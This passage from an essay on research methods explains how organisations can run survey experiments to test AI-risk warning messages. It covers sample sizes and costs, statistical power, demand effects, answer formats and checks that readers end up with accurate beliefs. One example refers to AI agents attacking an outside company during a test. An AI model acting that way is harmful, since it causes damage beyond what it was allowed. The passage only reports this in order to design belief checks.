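Estimating an interaction takes even more people. In a two-by-two test, a main effect compares two averages, each based on half the participants. The interaction combines four averages, each based on a quarter of them, and its random error is twice as large. Halving that error takes four times as many people, so an interaction as large as a main effect needs four times the total sample. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, thinks it more reasonable to expect an interaction half as large as the main effect, which would need 16 times the sample.

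Tappin and Hewitt put the price of a three-minute online survey at about $0.75 per person. The last column uses that price and leaves out the placebo group and the follow-up.

| What the test should detect | People per text | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points between two texts | 392 | 784 | $588 |
| 0.25 points between two texts | 1,568 | 3,136 | $2,352 |
| Main effect of 0.5 points, two-by-two | 196 | 784 | $588 |
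| Interaction of 0.5 points, two-by-two | 784 | 3,136 | $2,352 |
| Interaction of 0.25 points, two-by-two | 3,136 | 12,544 | $9,408 |
| Signatures rise from 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 2,180 | $1,635 |

If an organisation has found, with 392 people per text, that adding a catastrophe to a familiar story raises its score by 0.5 points, it will need at least 784 people for each of four texts to test whether that gain disappears when the story is strange. This follows a general rule from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that testing whether an effect disappears takes at least twice as many people per group as the test that found it. Psychologists often ignore this rule. According to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, the median power to detect a typical interaction in 159 recent studies was 18%. A small organisation might do better to choose a sample size for the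 two main effects and treat its estimate of the interaction as rough.

Asking the main question before the text as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, about 200 people per group are enough instead of 392. But participants may stick to their first answer or guess the study's purpose. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the reassuring evidence on this comes from just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. Asking only half the participants beforehand, as Alexander did, is a sensible compromise. The follow-up raises the number needed again because some people drop out. If 35% do, a group has to start with about 600 people to end with 392.

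Groups of 50, which the Existential Risk Observatory used, are far too small to rank messages. With the same standard deviation, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of 0.5 points, which gives a margin of error of about one point either way. If one text is better by 0.5 points, the test has a 17% chance of detecting the difference and a 16% chance of putting the worse text ahead. When the test does detect it, the measured difference will average about 1.25 points, two and a half times the true one, because only differences of about one point or more count as detected.

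Ranking more texts makes the ranking less reliable. If seven texts were all equally good, the highest- and lowest-scoring groups of 50 would still differ by almost a full point on average. The Observatory's seven news items differed by 0.8 points in how much they raised concern, so their ranking could easily have been noise. However, the Observatory measured changes in people's answers, which may vary less than the answers themselves, and in that case chance would produce a smaller gap.

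Even 392 people per group may be too few to choose between good messages. Tappin and Hewitt estimate from studies of vaccination messages that a typical message has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations and that most have effects between 0.06 and 0.14. If the effects of AI warnings vary as little, a test would need nearly 5,000 people per group to detect a typical difference between two warnings.

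An organisation can still choose without proof, because the example that does better in a modest test is more likely to be the better one. Tappin and Hewitt calculate that a health campaign with $105,000 to spend would increase its impact by about 4% by testing two messages on 900 people, or reduce it by about 2% if their assumptions are too optimistic. A group with a much smaller budget should probably share a test with others.

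### How such a test can mislead

A large sample reduces random noise but doesn't correct a badly designed question or an unsuitable panel. The organisation can check for signs of most of these errors.

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| People say what they think the researcher wants | The effect is larger among participants who, at random, learned what the researcher hoped to find |
| People call a text compelling without changing their minds | The text with the highest ratings is not the one that beats the placebo by most |
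| The answer format shifts estimates | Before reading anything, people who type a number and people who pick a range give different averages |
| The panel doesn't resemble the audience | Participants differ from the audience in age, education or use of AI, and the effect differs between those groups |
| The effect fades | The gap between the text and the placebo is smaller some weeks later |

Researchers disagree about how serious the first problem is. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently do so. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports a possible explanation, that participants don't notice enough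 to be helpful. If so, they aren't reading the warning closely either, and the test will underestimate its effect on an attentive reader. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. An organisation that tests messages on its own supporters has more reason to worry, because they know what it wants and would like it to succeed.

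Ratings of "compelling" are easy to collect, but they can't replace a measure of belief, as the dummy argument about music that AI Impacts tested shows. The answer format also affects people's estimates. In the same survey, people who chose from buttons gave substantially lower estimates of the risk than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because two of the buttons, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", made small answers look normal. People with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Using the same format for every group solves most of this, provided the organisation reports the difference between groups and doesn't present the estimates themselves as public opinion.

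A cheap online panel may still be adequate for choosing between messages. Tappin and Hewitt cite evidence that the effects of messages tend to differ little between kinds of people. The gap between a survey and real life is a bigger problem. Survey participants read the text because they are paid to, whereas most people scroll past. For political advertisements in the American downballot races of 2020, *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts the effect in the field at about a hundredth of the effect in a survey. The ranking of messages can also change. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess is that the better of two messages in a survey would also do better in the field about 66% of the time.

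### Checking that readers believe something true

A text can pass all these checks and still mislead people. If the test measures only worry, an exaggerated text may well score best, so the organisation also needs to find out what readers believe after reading it.

For an example based on a real event, the organisation can mix true and false statements and ask people which are correct. After a text about the Hugging Face break-in, it might include a true statement that AI agents attacked an outside company during a test, and a false one that investigators found the agents trying to take permanent control of that company. Suppose that 30% of the placebo group and 70% of readers accept the true statement, while 10% of the placebo group and 40% of readers accept the false one. Readers have learned something from the text, but they have also become much readier to believe anything alarming about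 AI. Without the false statement, the organisation would have seen only the 40-point gain on the true one.

Everyday examples need the same check. The organisation could ask readers of a story about a teenager's suicide how common they think such deaths are, then compare their answers with whatever evidence exists. If nobody knows the true figure, readers should understand that after reading the story.

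Testers can check whether a text leaves readers with false beliefs about the debate, even though nobody can mark an estimate of the chance of extinction as right or wrong. For example, a reader who finishes the text thinking that most AI researchers expect extinction has misunderstood the surveys. Testers can also ask readers to explain in their own words how the harm would come about, then have two people score the explanations without knowing which text each reader saw. This would identify readers who have become very worried about a machine that hates people when the text was about a machine with the wrong goal. Hou and colleagues found signs of a related side effect, in which people who had read about catastrophic risks later described a chatbot in more human terms.

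Finally, a random half of the readers could see the strongest objection to the text before they answer. A good objection should lower their confidence somewhat, but if nearly all of the text's effect disappears, the text probably left out something readers consider decisive.

The organisation should decide before the test how much misunderstanding it will accept. It might reject any text that raises belief in a false statement by more than five percentage points over the placebo, however much the text worries readers. It can often fix such a text by adding a sentence about what has not happened, then testing again to see whether readers noticed it.
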